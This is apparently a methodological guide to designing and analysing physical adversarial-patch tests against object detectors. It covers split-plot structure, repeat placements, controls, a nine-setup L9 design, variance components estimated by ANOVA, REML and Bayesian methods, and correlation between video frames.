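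When some conditions take much longer to change than others, experimenters usually end up with a split-plot design. The name comes from farming. *Split-Plot Designs*, by Jones and Nachtsheim, describes an experiment with irrigation applied to whole fields and fertiliser to smaller plots within them. In a patch test, moving lamps and a camera may take an hour and swapping a patch a few minutes, so the operator tests all the patches in one setup before building the next. An error in placing the lamps then affects every run in that setup. It cancels when the laboratory compares patches within the setup, but not when it compares one lighting condition with another.

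Ignoring this structure can reverse the conclusions. Jones and Nachtsheim illustrate this with a textbook experiment on how four coatings and three baking temperatures affect the corrosion resistance of steel bars. The experimenters heated the furnace six times, twice to each temperature, with one bar of each coating inside. The two batches at 360 °C averaged 78 and 35, although the conditions were supposedly the same. Treating the 24 bars as independent results gives a clear effect of temperature (p = 0.003, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the factor had no effect) and no clear effect of the coating (p = 0.386). The correct analysis counts only six heatings as evidence about temperature and gives the opposite result (p = 0.209 for temperature and p = 0.002 for the coating). A laboratory would make the same mistake if it set up a lamp once, tested twelve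 patches under it and counted twelve independent results about the lamp.

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's experiment also has a split-plot structure. They fixed each patch to a sheet of Plexiglas and left it untouched while they recorded under a halogen bulb and an LED bulb. Errors in placing the patch therefore don't affect their comparison between bulbs, but they do affect the comparison between patches. They describe only one placement for each combination of patch, position and distance, so nobody can tell how large these errors were.

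### What a repeat has to redo

Repeats capture only the variation in the steps that the tester carries out again.

| What the tester does again | What can change |
|---|---|
| Records more frames | Sensor noise, flicker, small movements of the target |
| Removes the patch and puts it back | Also the patch's position, angle and creases |
| Takes the setup apart and rebuilds it | Also the distance, the aim of the camera, the lamps and the pose |
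| Prints the patch again | The ink, the paper and the cutting, plus everything involved in placing the new sheet |

Capturing more frames is the easiest way to repeat a measurement, but usually the least informative. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero captured 500 frames in each condition. In 53 of the 80 recordings with a patch, the vase was detected in either all of the frames or none of them, so the other 499 frames added almost nothing to the first.

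If a tester places a patch *m* times and records *n* frames each time, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\text{variance between placements}}{m} + \frac{\text{variance between frames}}{m \times n}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 4 points between placements and 5 points between frames. One placement with 100 frames gives an average with a standard deviation of 4.03 points. Recording 1,000 frames lowers this only to 4.00, but dividing the 100 frames among four placements lowers it to 2.06.

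Results can also vary more when measurements are spread over time. ISO describes a study in which 35 laboratories measured copper in ore, and the standard deviation between results from different times was 1.5 times that under repeatability conditions. The variance was therefore 2.25 times as large, and someone who repeated the measurement straight away would have missed more than half of it. In chemical analysis generally, ISO puts the ratio of standard deviations at two or three when conditions such as the operator or the equipment change within one laboratory. These ratios come from chemical analysis, and the ratio for patch tests could be smaller or larger.

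Repeating every step at every level soon requires many runs. Two prints, each tested in two setups with two placements per setup, need eight runs per patch. ISO also describes a staggered design, which repeats each step only once. The laboratory would place the first print twice in one setup and once in a second setup, then test the second print once, making four runs. ISO warns that the estimates from staggered designs are less certain and harder to calculate.

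Operators can also easily skip a repeat by accident. If two consecutive runs use the same lighting, the operator will be tempted to leave the lamps in place, and both runs then share any error in how the lamps were placed. Jones and Nachtsheim say that experimenters commonly do this and then analyse the results as if they had reset everything. When the plan requires a new setup, the operator has to take the lamps down and put them up again, even if the lighting is supposed to stay the same.

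### Order, blinding and controls

Suppose an operator tests six patches twice each, in the order A, A, B, B and so on, while the lamps warm up and the score drop rises by half a point per run. Patch F will look 5 points stronger than patch A even if the two are equally strong. Random order spreads the drift over all the patches, where it counts as noise, but doesn't remove it. Minitab's *Worksheet randomization for a gage R&R study or a Wheeler's EMP study* describes a practical version in which an operator measures every part once in random order and then measures them all again in a new order. This also keeps most repeats of the same patch apart, so the operator has to remove the patch and place it again between them. The order of the setups should be random too, because otherwise one operator might do all their tests in the first week.

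6sigma.us' *Rules for Running a Gauge Capability Study* reproduces rules from the Automotive Industry Action Group, under which operators should not know which part they are measuring. The person running the study keeps the record of which part is which. Operators in a patch test can see the pattern, so they can't be completely blind, but they don't need to know who designed it or whether anyone expects it to work. More importantly, they shouldn't see the detector's score during the test, because they could adjust the patch until it seems to work.

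ISO also warns that operators may let one result influence the next, which biases the estimates of repeatability and reproducibility. Someone who remembers a drop of 40 points may adjust the second placement until it agrees with the first, making the test look more repeatable than it is. Where this risk is serious, ISO suggests measuring two very similar materials instead of the same material twice. For patches, two designs from neighbouring steps of the same optimisation might work if their results are equally noisy.

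Controls show how much of the score drop comes from the adversarial pattern. The recording without a patch is the baseline. A blank patch shows the effect of covering part of the target, and a random pattern shows the effect of covering it with something busy and colourful.

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's results show why the blank patch is needed. To score each patch, they took the share of frames with a detection when no patch was present, subtracted the share when the patch was present, and averaged the difference over 20 combinations of distance, position and bulb.

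| Patch | Average drop in detection rate |
|---|---|
| Adversarial, trained on two image collections | 0.536 |
| Adversarial, trained on one collection | 0.424 |
| Plain white paper | 0.241 |
| Adversarial, trained on one collection with a simpler objective | 0.135 |

White paper caused a larger drop than one of the adversarial patches, and its drop was 45% as large as that of the best one. Without the white square, a tester would have attributed all of these drops to the patterns. Random noise had a similar effect when Bagley and colleagues pasted patches into photographs digitally. It lowered the average precision (a measure of detection accuracy) of the detector DETR from 100% to 77.7%, while their own patch, SPAP-1, lowered it to 48.9%. The drop from random noise was therefore 44% as large as the drop from SPAP-1.

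The baseline also needs repeated tests, under the same conditions as the patches. In Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's tests with the vase one inch from the Plexiglas under the LED bulb, the detector did not detect the bare vase in any of 500 frames, so no patch could lower the detection rate. With the white paper in place, it made 500 detections. They also recorded the bare vase only in the central position, always before the patches, and used the same baseline for the position to the right. The patches' scores for that position therefore include any effect of moving the vase and any drift after the baseline recording.

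If a laboratory records only one baseline per setup, an error in that baseline shifts the score drops of all patches in the setup together and looks like a difference between setups. Recording the bare target again before each placement avoids this but requires more recordings.

### Cut-outs, screens and simulations

To test their superpixel patches, Bagley and colleagues built a protocol around cardboard cut-outs and a screen that keeps conditions largely constant. The patches consist of blocks of uniform colour that should remain visible from a distance. They viewed six cut-outs from up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees up or down. They say the protocol "factors out" inconsistencies from reprinting, human poses and patch placement.

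If placing a paper patch by hand adds a standard deviation of 4 points to each result, it adds a standard deviation of 5.7 points to the difference between two patches. Showing the patches on a fixed screen removes nearly all of that. But this setup can't be used to estimate the variance from printing, posing, placing or lighting, and an error bar from repeated recordings would be too narrow for a patch on someone's shirt.

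When Bagley and colleagues tested the patches on real people, they found that the patches worked only some of the time and remained sensitive to lighting, pose and position. They caution against comparing the scores from matching frames of two patches, because the person's movements were only approximately the same. This variation in pose is part of the noise that using cardboard had removed. To measure it, they would have needed the same person to repeat the same pose with the same patch several times.

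Simulation gives even more control. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested 23 attacks against 48 detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator. Every attack appears in the same weather and sunlight and from the same camera positions, alongside matching images with no attack and others with random noise. Lian and colleagues argue that researchers can rarely capture such closely matched images in the real world, and they describe the losses between digital pattern and physical object as "often uncontrollable and unpredictable". Those losses are a large part of what a variance study should measure, but a simulator provides no estimate of them.

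Rendering can, however, cross many more scenes and lighting conditions than a laboratory could test. Twenty scenes under 24 positions of the sun make 480 combinations, and a computer can render every patch in all of them. The results would show whether lighting affects some scenes more than others, at least for rendered patches, and would help in deciding which combinations a physical test can leave out.

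In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) rendered simulated patches onto 14,651 road signs in real street photographs, matching the angle and light of each sign. The photographs cover a wide range of scenes and lighting, but each sign appears in only one place, in one light and through one camera, so the spread of results across photographs cannot be divided among its sources. Because the patches are simulated, they have no printing or placement errors.

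To check the rendering, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs in four scenes and lighting conditions, with and without a real patch. They then compared the corners and colours of the rendered patches with those of the real ones in the 44 pairs of photographs. This is a good check of the patches' appearance, but it doesn't test whether the detector responds equally to real and rendered patches.

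Their comparison with a cruder simulation shows that a test can mislead when it leaves out real variation. The crude version pasted a standard drawing of each sign onto random backgrounds. A 10-by-10-inch patch then had a success rate of 73.1% against the detector Faster R-CNN, compared with 39.2% on the photographs. Hingun and colleagues also found no clear relationship between the two success rates across types of sign, so the crude test was unreliable even for ranking the attacks, which it could still have done correctly if it had overestimated every result by the same amount.

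### An experiment with nine setups

A hypothetical laboratory tests printed patches against a person detector and wants to know how much the score drop depends on the operator, the camera, the scene and the lighting. Its claim covers operators, cameras, scenes and lighting in general, not just those tested, so all four are random factors. It draws three operators from its staff, three cameras from a list of current models, and three scenes and three kinds of lighting from places where the detector will be used. It also draws six patches from the larger collection it expects to test, including weak ones.

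The operator places each patch twice in every setup and records the bare target before each placement. The laboratory uses a single print of each patch, so the printer's errors count as part of the patch.

Testing every combination would need 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 setups and, with six patches and two placements, 972 runs. The laboratory builds only nine of these setups, which reduces the total to 108 runs.

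| | Camera 1 | Camera 2 | Camera 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | Setup 1: scene 1, lighting 1 | Setup 2: scene 2, lighting 2 | Setup 3: scene 3, lighting 3 |
| Operator 2 | Setup 4: scene 2, lighting 3 | Setup 5: scene 3, lighting 1 | Setup 6: scene 1, lighting 2 |
| Operator 3 | Setup 7: scene 3, lighting 2 | Setup 8: scene 1, lighting 3 | Setup 9: scene 2, lighting 1 |

NIST's *Three-level, mixed-level and fractional factorial designs* lists this arrangement as the L9 array. Every operator works once with each camera, once in each scene and once in each kind of lighting, and every other pair of sources is balanced in the same way. If camera 3 adds 6 points to every score drop measured with it, each operator's average rises by 2 points and the differences between operators stay the same.

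The 108 results provide 107 degrees of freedom, or independent comparisons. Three operators, for example, provide two, because the difference between the first and third can be calculated from the other two differences.

| Source | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|
| Patches | 5 |
| Operator, camera, scene and lighting | 2 each, 8 in total |
| Interactions of patch with each of the four | 10 each, 40 in total |
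| Repeat placements | 54 |
| Total | 107 |

The 54 degrees of freedom come from the 54 combinations of patch and setup, each of which contributes one difference between its two placements. The table also shows that the plan has only two degrees of freedom for estimating how much operators in general differ, so that estimate will be rough.

Using nine setups instead of 81 saves 864 runs, but it also mixes the main effects with interactions among the four sources, such as a camera that does badly in one kind of lighting. All 81 setups would leave 72 degrees of freedom for these interactions. The nine setups leave none, as SigmaZone, a software vendor, points out in its description of the array. Suppose camera 3 loses 9 points under lighting 3 and works normally otherwise. That combination occurs only in setup 3, so the averages for operator 1 and scene 3 both fall by 3 points relative to the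 other operators and scenes, although neither caused the problem. In the same way, an interaction between any two sources distorts the estimates for the other two. The interaction of patch with camera is also mixed with more complicated interactions, such as a patch that fails only for one operator in one kind of lighting.

SigmaZone advises following up on a large effect in such a design rather than quoting its size. In the example, the laboratory could rebuild setup 3 with another operator. If the scores were low again, operator 1 would not be the cause.

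Errors in building the setups also affect the estimates for the four sources, because the nine setups allow eight comparisons and the sources use all eight. If an operator puts a lamp slightly too far away in setup 5, the effect becomes part of the estimates for operator 2, camera 2, scene 3 and lighting 1. The laboratory could measure these errors by building every setup twice and placing each patch once per build. This also takes 108 runs, with nine degrees of freedom for rebuilding and 45 for the remainder.

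The laboratory chooses the original plan because it takes the least time, and accepts that its estimates for the four sources include some variation from building the setups. If a setup takes an hour to build and a run takes five minutes, the original plan takes 18 hours, building every setup twice takes 27, and the full crossing takes 162. A completely random order, with a new setup for each of the 108 runs, would take 117 hours. The laboratory also tests a blank patch and a random pattern once in each setup. These 18 extra runs add an hour and a half, and the laboratory keeps them out of the main analysis.

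The mixing does less harm to comparisons between patches. All six patches go through all nine setups, so a misplaced lamp or an awkward pairing of camera and lighting matters only if it affects some patches more than others. In that case, it adds to the patch-by-condition interactions, which together have 40 degrees of freedom.

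## Estimating the size of each source from a continuous score

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) estimates variance components by comparing averages. If the average score drop varies between lighting conditions by more than the scatter of single runs can explain, the excess estimates the variance that lighting contributes.

### From averages to a variance component

*One- and two-way random effects models* (Gregory, 2026) demonstrates the steps using the strength of fishing-net material from four randomly chosen machines. The arithmetic would be the same for one patch tested five times in each of four setups.

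| Machine | Strength of five samples | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, 127, 129, 126, 128 | 127.6 |
| 2 | 121, 120, 123, 122, 125 | 122.2 |
| 3 | 126, 125, 127, 125, 124 | 125.4 |
| 4 | 125, 126, 129, 128, 127 | 127.0 |

The overall average is 125.55. To get the sum of squares for machines, Gregory squares each machine's distance from that average and counts it once for each of the five samples:

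$$5 \times (2.05^2 + 3.35^2 + 0.15^2 + 1.45^2) = 87.75$$

The sum of squares within machines is 35.20, found by adding the squared distances of the 20 samples from their own machine's average. Adding the sum of squares between machines gives 122.95, the sum of squares of all 20 results around the overall average.

A mean square is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom. There are 3 degrees of freedom for the four machines and 16 for the samples within them, so the mean squares are 29.25 between machines and 2.20 within machines.

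The expected mean square is the value that a mean square would average over many repetitions of the whole experiment, written in terms of the variance components. Within machines, it is simply the variance between samples from one machine. Between machines, it is that same variance plus five times the machine component. The first part is there because averages of five samples would differ a little even if the machines were identical. Setting the observed mean squares equal to the expected ones and solving gives

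$$\text{machine component} = \frac{29.25 - 2.20}{5} = 5.41$$

The averages give the same answer. The variance of the four averages is 5.85. Chance scatter in an average of five samples accounts for 2.20 / 5 = 0.44 of it, which leaves 5.41. Machines therefore contribute 71% of the variance of a single sample (5.41 out of 7.61).

With more sources, the calculation has more steps of the same kind. For a balanced experiment, *Analysis of variance* (Gelman, 2005) describes starting with the repeats at the bottom of the table and working upwards, using the components already found to calculate how much to subtract at each step.

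### The nine-setup experiment

The table below applies this to the 108 runs of the nine-setup experiment. The data are invented, with values chosen to make the components whole numbers. The score drop is in percentage points, so the components are in squared percentage points.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Subtract | Divide by | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
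| Patch | 10,575 | 5 | 2,115 | 315 | 18 | 100 |
| Lighting | 4,926 | 2 | 2,463 | 159 | 36 | 64 |
| Scene | 2,802 | 2 | 1,401 | 105 | 36 | 36 |
| Camera | 1,278 | 2 | 639 | 63 | 36 | 16 |
| Operator | 318 | 2 | 159 | 15 | 36 | 4 |
| Patch by lighting | 1,590 | 10 | 159 | 9 | 6 | 25 |
| Patch by scene | 1,050 | 10 | 105 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Patch by camera | 630 | 10 | 63 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Patch by operator | 150 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
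| Repeats | 486 | 54 | 9 | | | 9 |
| Total | 23,805 | 107 | | | | 280 |

The repeats come first, and their mean square of 9 needs no correction.

Next come the interactions. Each patch has six runs under each lighting (three setups with two placements each), so

$$\text{expected mean square of an interaction} = \text{repeats} + 6 \times \text{its component}$$

For patch by lighting, (159 − 9) / 6 = 25.

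Each lighting has 36 runs, and a difference between two lightings also contains the accidents of how these six patches reacted to them. The amount to subtract is therefore the mean square of the interaction, not that of the repeats:

$$\text{expected mean square of a source} = \text{that of its interaction with patch} + 36 \times \text{its component}$$

For lighting, (2,463 − 159) / 36 = 64.

A patch's average covers 18 runs and picks up noise from all four interactions:

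$$\text{expected mean square of patch} = \text{repeats} + 6 \times \text{sum of the four interaction components} + 18 \times \text{patch component}$$

The interaction components add up to 51, so the amount to subtract is 9 + 306 = 315, and the patch component is (2,115 − 315) / 18 = 100.

Mean squares are a poor guide to the size of each source until they are converted to variance components. Lighting has a larger mean square than patch but a smaller component, because each lighting's average is taken over twice as many runs as each patch's. Operator and patch by lighting both have a mean square of 159, but their components are 4 and 25. Gelman likewise notes that the sources with the largest sums of squares don't necessarily have the largest components.

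The ordinary variance of the 108 results, 23,805 / 107 = 222, is also misleading. It is well below the total of 280 because the results share only three lightings, three scenes and so on. The larger figure applies to a new patch tested with a new operator, camera, scene and lighting.

The laboratory can report one number per source by adding each interaction to the source it belongs to. Manufacturers do something similar. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for gage R&R table in Crossed Gage R&R Study* adds the operator-by-part interaction to the operator component and calls the sum reproducibility.

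| Source, with its interaction | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 | 35.7% |
| Lighting | 64 + 25 = 89 | 31.8% |
| Scene | 36 + 16 = 52 | 18.6% |
| Camera | 16 + 9 = 25 | 8.9% |
| Operator | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1.8% |
| Repeats | 9 | 3.2% |

Repeating a run without changing anything would therefore reveal about 3% of the variance. The figures for the four sources also include errors in building the setups and any interactions among the sources, because nine setups can't separate these from the sources' own effects.

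The shares depend on which patches the laboratory tested. If the patches had been more alike, with a component of 25 instead of 100, their share would have been 12% with the same noise. Hoffa and Laux (2007), in *Gauge R&R*, had this problem when testing instruments for measuring tiny plastic parts. One instrument was precise enough for the customer's tolerance, but by the usual formula it could not tell the ten parts apart. The parts had all come from one mould cavity at one time, so they probably differed very little. A laboratory should therefore report the components as well as the percentages.

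The patch component also changes meaning if the laboratory treats lighting as fixed. In one common version of the model, a patch's strength is its average over only these three lightings. The patch-by-lighting interaction no longer counts as noise in that average, so the component becomes (2,115 − 165) / 18 = 108. Another version leaves it at 100. Purdue University's *Factorial Experiment with Random Effects* says statisticians don't fully agree on which version to use, so a report should name the one used.

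### What three lightings can establish

The lighting component of 64 corresponds to a standard deviation of 8 points, but it rests on only three lightings. If lighting effects follow a normal distribution, the sum of squares for lighting divided by its expected mean square follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. Such a quantity falls between 0.0506 and 7.38 in 95% of experiments. The approximate limits for the component are therefore

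$$\frac{4926/7.38 - 159}{36} \approx 14 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{4926/0.0506 - 159}{36} \approx 2700$$

That corresponds to a standard deviation between 4 and 52 points. If score drops lie between 0 and 100, their standard deviation cannot exceed 50, so the data provide no useful upper limit.

The same calculation for the other components gives these approximate intervals. They are slightly too narrow because the method treats the subtracted amount as exact.

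| Component | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 | 28 to 690 |
| Lighting | 64 | 14 to 2,700 |
| Scene | 36 | 8 to 1,500 |
| Camera | 16 | 3 to 700 |
| Operator | 4 | 0.8 to 170 |
| Patch by lighting | 25 | 11 to 80 |
| Patch by scene | 16 | 7 to 52 |
| Patch by camera | 9 | 4 to 31 |
| Patch by operator | 1 | 0 to 6 |
| Repeats | 9 | 6 to 14 |

The experiment doesn't even establish the order of the four sources. If lighting and scene had equal expected mean squares, the observed mean square for lighting would still be at least as far ahead as it was here in 36% of experiments. For lighting and operator, the largest and smallest of the four, the figure is 6%. The interactions are estimated much more precisely because each has ten degrees of freedom. The interval for lighting would narrow substantially only if more lighting conditions were tested.

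With so few levels, other methods can give very different intervals. A common alternative, Satterthwaite's approximation, treats the estimated component as a multiple of a chi-squared variable and calculates suitable degrees of freedom for it. For lighting, it gives 1.75 degrees of freedom and an interval from 16 to about 4,000. Purdue University applies it to a gauge study in which three operators measured 20 parts twice each. The estimated operator component is 0.015, and the interval runs from 0.002 to 270,781, which is absurdly wide for measurements that mostly lie between 17 and 28. An interval based on the estimate's standard error runs from −0.05 to 0.08, which looks far too precise and includes negative values that are impossible for a variance. The method used above for lighting gives 0 to 1.3 for the operator component.

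This uncertainty concerns lighting in general. The laboratory knows much more about the three lightings it tested, because the difference between two of their averages has a standard error of only about 3 points. Gelman draws the same distinction between the existing levels of a factor and new ones, and points out that with two levels and plenty of data, the difference between the two can be estimated almost exactly while the population variance remains nearly unknown. A company that treats its three lightings as fixed can ignore the limit of 2,700.

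### Negative estimates

The method subtracts one noisy mean square from another, so its estimate of a variance can be negative even though a variance can't be. In Purdue University's gauge study, the mean square is 0.71 for the operator-by-part interaction and 0.99 for the repeats, so the estimated interaction variance is (0.71 − 0.99) / 2 = −0.14.

Negative estimates are common when a component is small. If operators in the nine-setup experiment did not differ, the operator estimate would be negative about 60% of the time. Even with a true component of 4, the estimate would be negative in about 9% of experiments.

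Minitab's *Assessing sources of variation with variance components* suggests replacing a negative estimate with zero as one option, but warns that this makes the estimator biased. If lighting contributed nothing, the estimates would average zero over many experiments. Replacing every negative estimate with zero would raise that average to about 1.8. This matters little for a single experiment, but someone who pools estimates from many laboratories should keep the negative values.

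A zero in a published table needs a note if it replaces a negative variance estimate. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) used ANOVA to separate language models' preferences from the effects of the prompts used to elicit them. Hung sets negative components to zero but names each one, because a negative estimate means the experiment could not separate the source from noise, not that the source contributes nothing.

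Some of the zero estimates in the same paper have a different cause. Hung rescaled the scores within each combination of model and prompt format, which removed any overall difference between models or formats before the analysis. A laboratory would likewise reduce its lighting component to zero if it divided each score drop by the average drop for the same setup.

### Missing runs and restricted maximum likelihood

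The simple formulas apply only when every combination has the same number of runs. If a memory card fails and the laboratory loses four runs, the sums of squares for different sources overlap, and the multipliers 6, 18 and 36 no longer hold. For a single source, Purdue University's *Experiments with Random Effects* gives a correction that replaces the number of runs per level with an adjusted number. For four setups with 5, 5, 5 and 1 runs, the adjusted number is 3.75, slightly less than the average of 4. With several crossed sources, such corrections become complicated.

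Balancing a dataset by discarding data can remove a large share of it. In Hung, 158 of 3,000 combinations (about 5%) had no score. Keeping every prompt format and every question meant dropping three of the eight models, which left 62.5% of the data.

Most analysts now use restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which searches for the variance components that would make the observed differences most probable, without allowing any component to be negative. "Restricted" means that the method uses only the part of the data that does not depend on the overall average or any other fixed effects. This corrects for having estimated the average from the same data, as dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* does for an ordinary variance.

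In balanced data with no negative estimates, REML gives the same answer as ANOVA. Gregory gets 5.41 and 2.20 for the fishing nets with both methods, and the laboratory would get the same ten components for its 108 runs. The methods differ when an ANOVA estimate is negative. In Purdue University's gauge study, REML sets the interaction to zero and combines the interaction and repeat sums of squares, which lowers the repeat variance from 0.99 to (27.05 + 59.50) / 98 = 0.88.

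Nobody can check REML estimates by hand. *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, a published reply to Gelman, makes this point in favour of the older estimates, which are simple combinations of quantities calculated directly from the data. When the data are balanced, computing both kinds of estimate takes a few minutes and catches mistakes in how the model was specified.

REML also can't correct for data that are missing for reasons related to the scores. Hung's missing scores came almost entirely from three models. If a laboratory loses runs because one camera can't focus in dim light, the remaining runs will make that camera look better than it is, whatever the method.

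### Bayesian estimates with few levels

The REML estimate of a variance component can be zero even when the data are consistent with a large component. In an example from Gelman, the REML estimate of a standard deviation is zero, although the data are also consistent with values as high as 10 or 20. Using the zero in later calculations would make the results look too precise. Chung, Gelman and colleagues (2015), in *Weakly Informative Prior for Point Estimation of Covariance Matrices in Hierarchical Models*, say that likelihood methods often give degenerate estimates of this kind when there are few groups.

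A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value was before the experiment. It produces a range of plausible values instead of one best value, and later calculations can average over that range.

With only three lightings, the choice of prior strongly affects the result. The intervals below are for the standard deviation between lightings in the nine-setup experiment, calculated by treating the patch-by-lighting mean square as exact. A half-normal prior is the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, and a smaller scale makes large values less plausible.

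| Prior for the standard deviation | Approximate 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|
| Uniform, with no upper limit | 5 to more than 300 |
| Half-normal, scale 20 | 4 to 33 |
| Half-normal, scale 10 | 4 to 20 |

The lower limit hardly changes between priors, so it comes from the data, but the upper limit comes mostly from the prior. Relying on the prior isn't necessarily a fault, because the laboratory knows that lighting can't shift score drops by 300 points, and the uniform prior ignores this. But a laboratory that reports "4 to 20" has to explain where the 20 came from and should show the result with at least one other reasonable prior.

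Advice on priors has changed. *Generalized fiducial inference for normal linear mixed models* (2012) reports Gelman's suggestion of a uniform prior on the standard deviation when there are at least five groups. With fewer than three, that prior doesn't yield a valid probability distribution. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, recommends the half-*t* family for small numbers of groups and warns of serious problems with the then-popular inverse-gamma priors. A later post on his blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), favours a half-normal with a scale of one unit. For a patch test, the tester still has to decide how many points a unit is, ideally before seeing the data.

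### Checking the residuals

A residual is the difference between a result and the fitted model's value for it. The estimates assume that residuals are about equally large everywhere, roughly normally distributed, and independent. Gregory recommends plotting them against the fitted values to check the first assumption and against a normal distribution to check the second. The laboratory has to ensure independence through the way it runs the experiment, because a plot cannot guarantee it. The effects of the lightings should also follow a normal distribution, but three lightings are too few to check this.

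Residual plots can reveal unusual measurements, as in Gregory's second example, where four machines measured triglycerides, a type of blood fat, twice on each of four days. The repeat variance is 17.90, but the residual plots look suspicious and Gregory advises caution. Most of the 16 pairs of repeats differ by less than 5 units, but one pair reads 132.1 and 149.7. That pair accounts for 54% of the sum of squares for repeats, and without it the repeat variance would be 8.8. In a patch test, a pair like this would be a reason to check the recordings. If the patch had come loose, the laboratory could exclude the run and report the exclusion. If nothing went wrong, the run stays in, because occasional large differences are part of the noise.

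Score drops probably violate the assumption of equal spread, because scores are limited to between 0 and 1 and vary most for half-successful patches. An average repeat variance of 9 could hide variances of 2 for some patches and 20 for others. Each patch is placed twice in each setup, so this is easy to check by plotting the difference between the two score drops against their average.

The limits on the score can also create interactions. Suppose a detector calculates its score from an internal value with the logistic function, and dim light lowers that value by 1 in every picture. The internal value is 3 for the bare target in good light, 0 with patch A and −3 with patch B.

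| | Score drop in good light | Score drop in dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 45 | 61 |
| Patch B | 91 | 86 |

Dim light changes the internal value equally in all cases, yet it raises A's score drop by 16 points and lowers B's by 4. A patch-by-lighting interaction would therefore appear in an analysis of points but not in an analysis of internal values. If readers will use the results in points, the interaction matters to them and the laboratory should report it. But it isn't evidence that the light changed the camera's image of one patch more than the other.

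### Why a p-value does not measure size

Many programs print a p-value beside each source. For the nine-setup experiment, this p-value comes from comparing the source's mean square with the mean square of its interaction with patch.

| Source | Component | Ratio of mean squares | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 64 | 15.5 | 0.0009 |
| Scene | 36 | 13.3 | 0.0015 |
| Camera | 16 | 10.1 | 0.0039 |
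| Operator | 4 | 10.6 | 0.0034 |

The operator has a smaller p-value than the camera, although its variance component is only a quarter as large. Changing the operator shifts the scores of different patches by almost the same amount, so the comparison between operators has little noise and even a small difference is detectable.

P-values also shrink as the experiment grows, even if the operators' habits stay the same. With two placements per setup, the patch-by-operator component of 1 has a p-value of about 0.11. With 20 placements and the same component, the ratio of mean squares would rise from 1.7 to about 7.7 and the p-value would be far below 0.001.

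For the triglyceride data, the standard ANOVA table compares the machines with the repeats and gives p = 0.0000007. Gregory explains that when machines and days are chosen at random, the correct comparison is with the machine-by-day interaction, which gives p = 0.014.

A large p-value doesn't show that a source is small. In Purdue University's gauge study, operators have p = 0.17, but the interval for their variance component runs from 0 to 1.3, which includes values larger than the repeat variance of 0.99. In his *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"* (2005), Gelman says that in his own applied work he is interested in how important a factor is, rather than in whether it has an effect. In a patch test, operators, cameras, scenes and lighting almost certainly all have some effect, so a laboratory learns more from the component and its interval than from a p-value.

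## When the result is a count of successful frames

Many physical tests report the share of frames in which an attack succeeded. These shares often look more precise than they are, because frames from one recording aren't independent tests.

For example, the cut-out patches of Wei, Huang and colleagues succeeded in 73.5% of about 200 frames when the wearer faced the camera. The frames came from 20 seconds of video at 10 frames a second, during which the wearer moved by up to 5 degrees. If the frames were independent, the standard error would be

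$$\sqrt{\frac{0.735 \times 0.265}{200}} \approx 0.031$$

or 3.1 points. But all 200 frames show the same placement of the patch in the same room.

### How many tests 200 frames are worth

The design effect is the factor by which correlation between results multiplies the variance of their average. For *m* frames per run and an intraclass correlation of *ρ*, it is

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

*Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* (Martin, Girling and colleagues, 2016) gives this formula for medical trials that assign whole general practices to a treatment. Patients at the same practice tend to have similar results, as do frames from the same run.

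The correlation for the patch recording is unknown, but if it were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5. The 200 frames would then carry about as much information as two independent frames, and the standard error would be about 31 points.

| Assumed intraclass correlation | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent frames | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 3.1 |
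| 0.01 | 3.0 | 67 | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | 20.9 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 100.5 | 2 | 31 |
| 1 | 200 | 1 | 44 |

A correlation of only 0.1 between video frames reduces 200 frames to the equivalent of about ten independent ones. The common convention of calling correlations below 0.50 low, which *A simulation study for evaluating the performance of clustering measures* repeats, is therefore misleading for video.

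An experiment with printed eyeglasses provides a rough check on the assumed intraclass correlation of 0.5. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) had three people wear glasses with adversarial patterns so that four face-recognition networks would mistake them for someone else. The success rate ranged from 3% to 100% across the twelve combinations of wearer and network, each with about 75 video frames. Scoring each frame as 0 or 1 and comparing the variance between and within the twelve attacks, as with the fishing nets, gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.49. Repeated runs of one patch on one person would probably give a lower value, because the twelve attacks differ in wearer, network and pattern.

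A single recording can't show which row of the table applies. Streaks of failures, perhaps whenever the wearer turns left, would show that neighbouring frames are alike. But the effect of the placement is the same in every frame, so it can't be seen without a second run. The correlation also depends on what changes between runs. It will be lower if the operator only removes and reapplies the patch than if each run takes place in a different room.

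Using fewer frames from a recording has little effect on the success rate or its standard error. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) reports that, in a test of altered road signs filmed from a moving car, sampling the video more sparsely did not significantly change the success rates. With a correlation of 0.5, keeping 20 of the 200 patch frames would raise the standard error only from 31 to 32 points. Taking 20 frames from each of ten runs would lower it to 10 points.

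### The logistic mixed model

Analysis of variance can divide up the variation in success rates, but it assumes equally large noise everywhere. The noise in a yes-or-no result depends on the rate itself, and is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. A logistic mixed model avoids this problem by working with the odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A success rate of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and 80% to odds of 4. The logarithm of the odds can take any value, so the usual sum of terms can't predict a rate above 100%:

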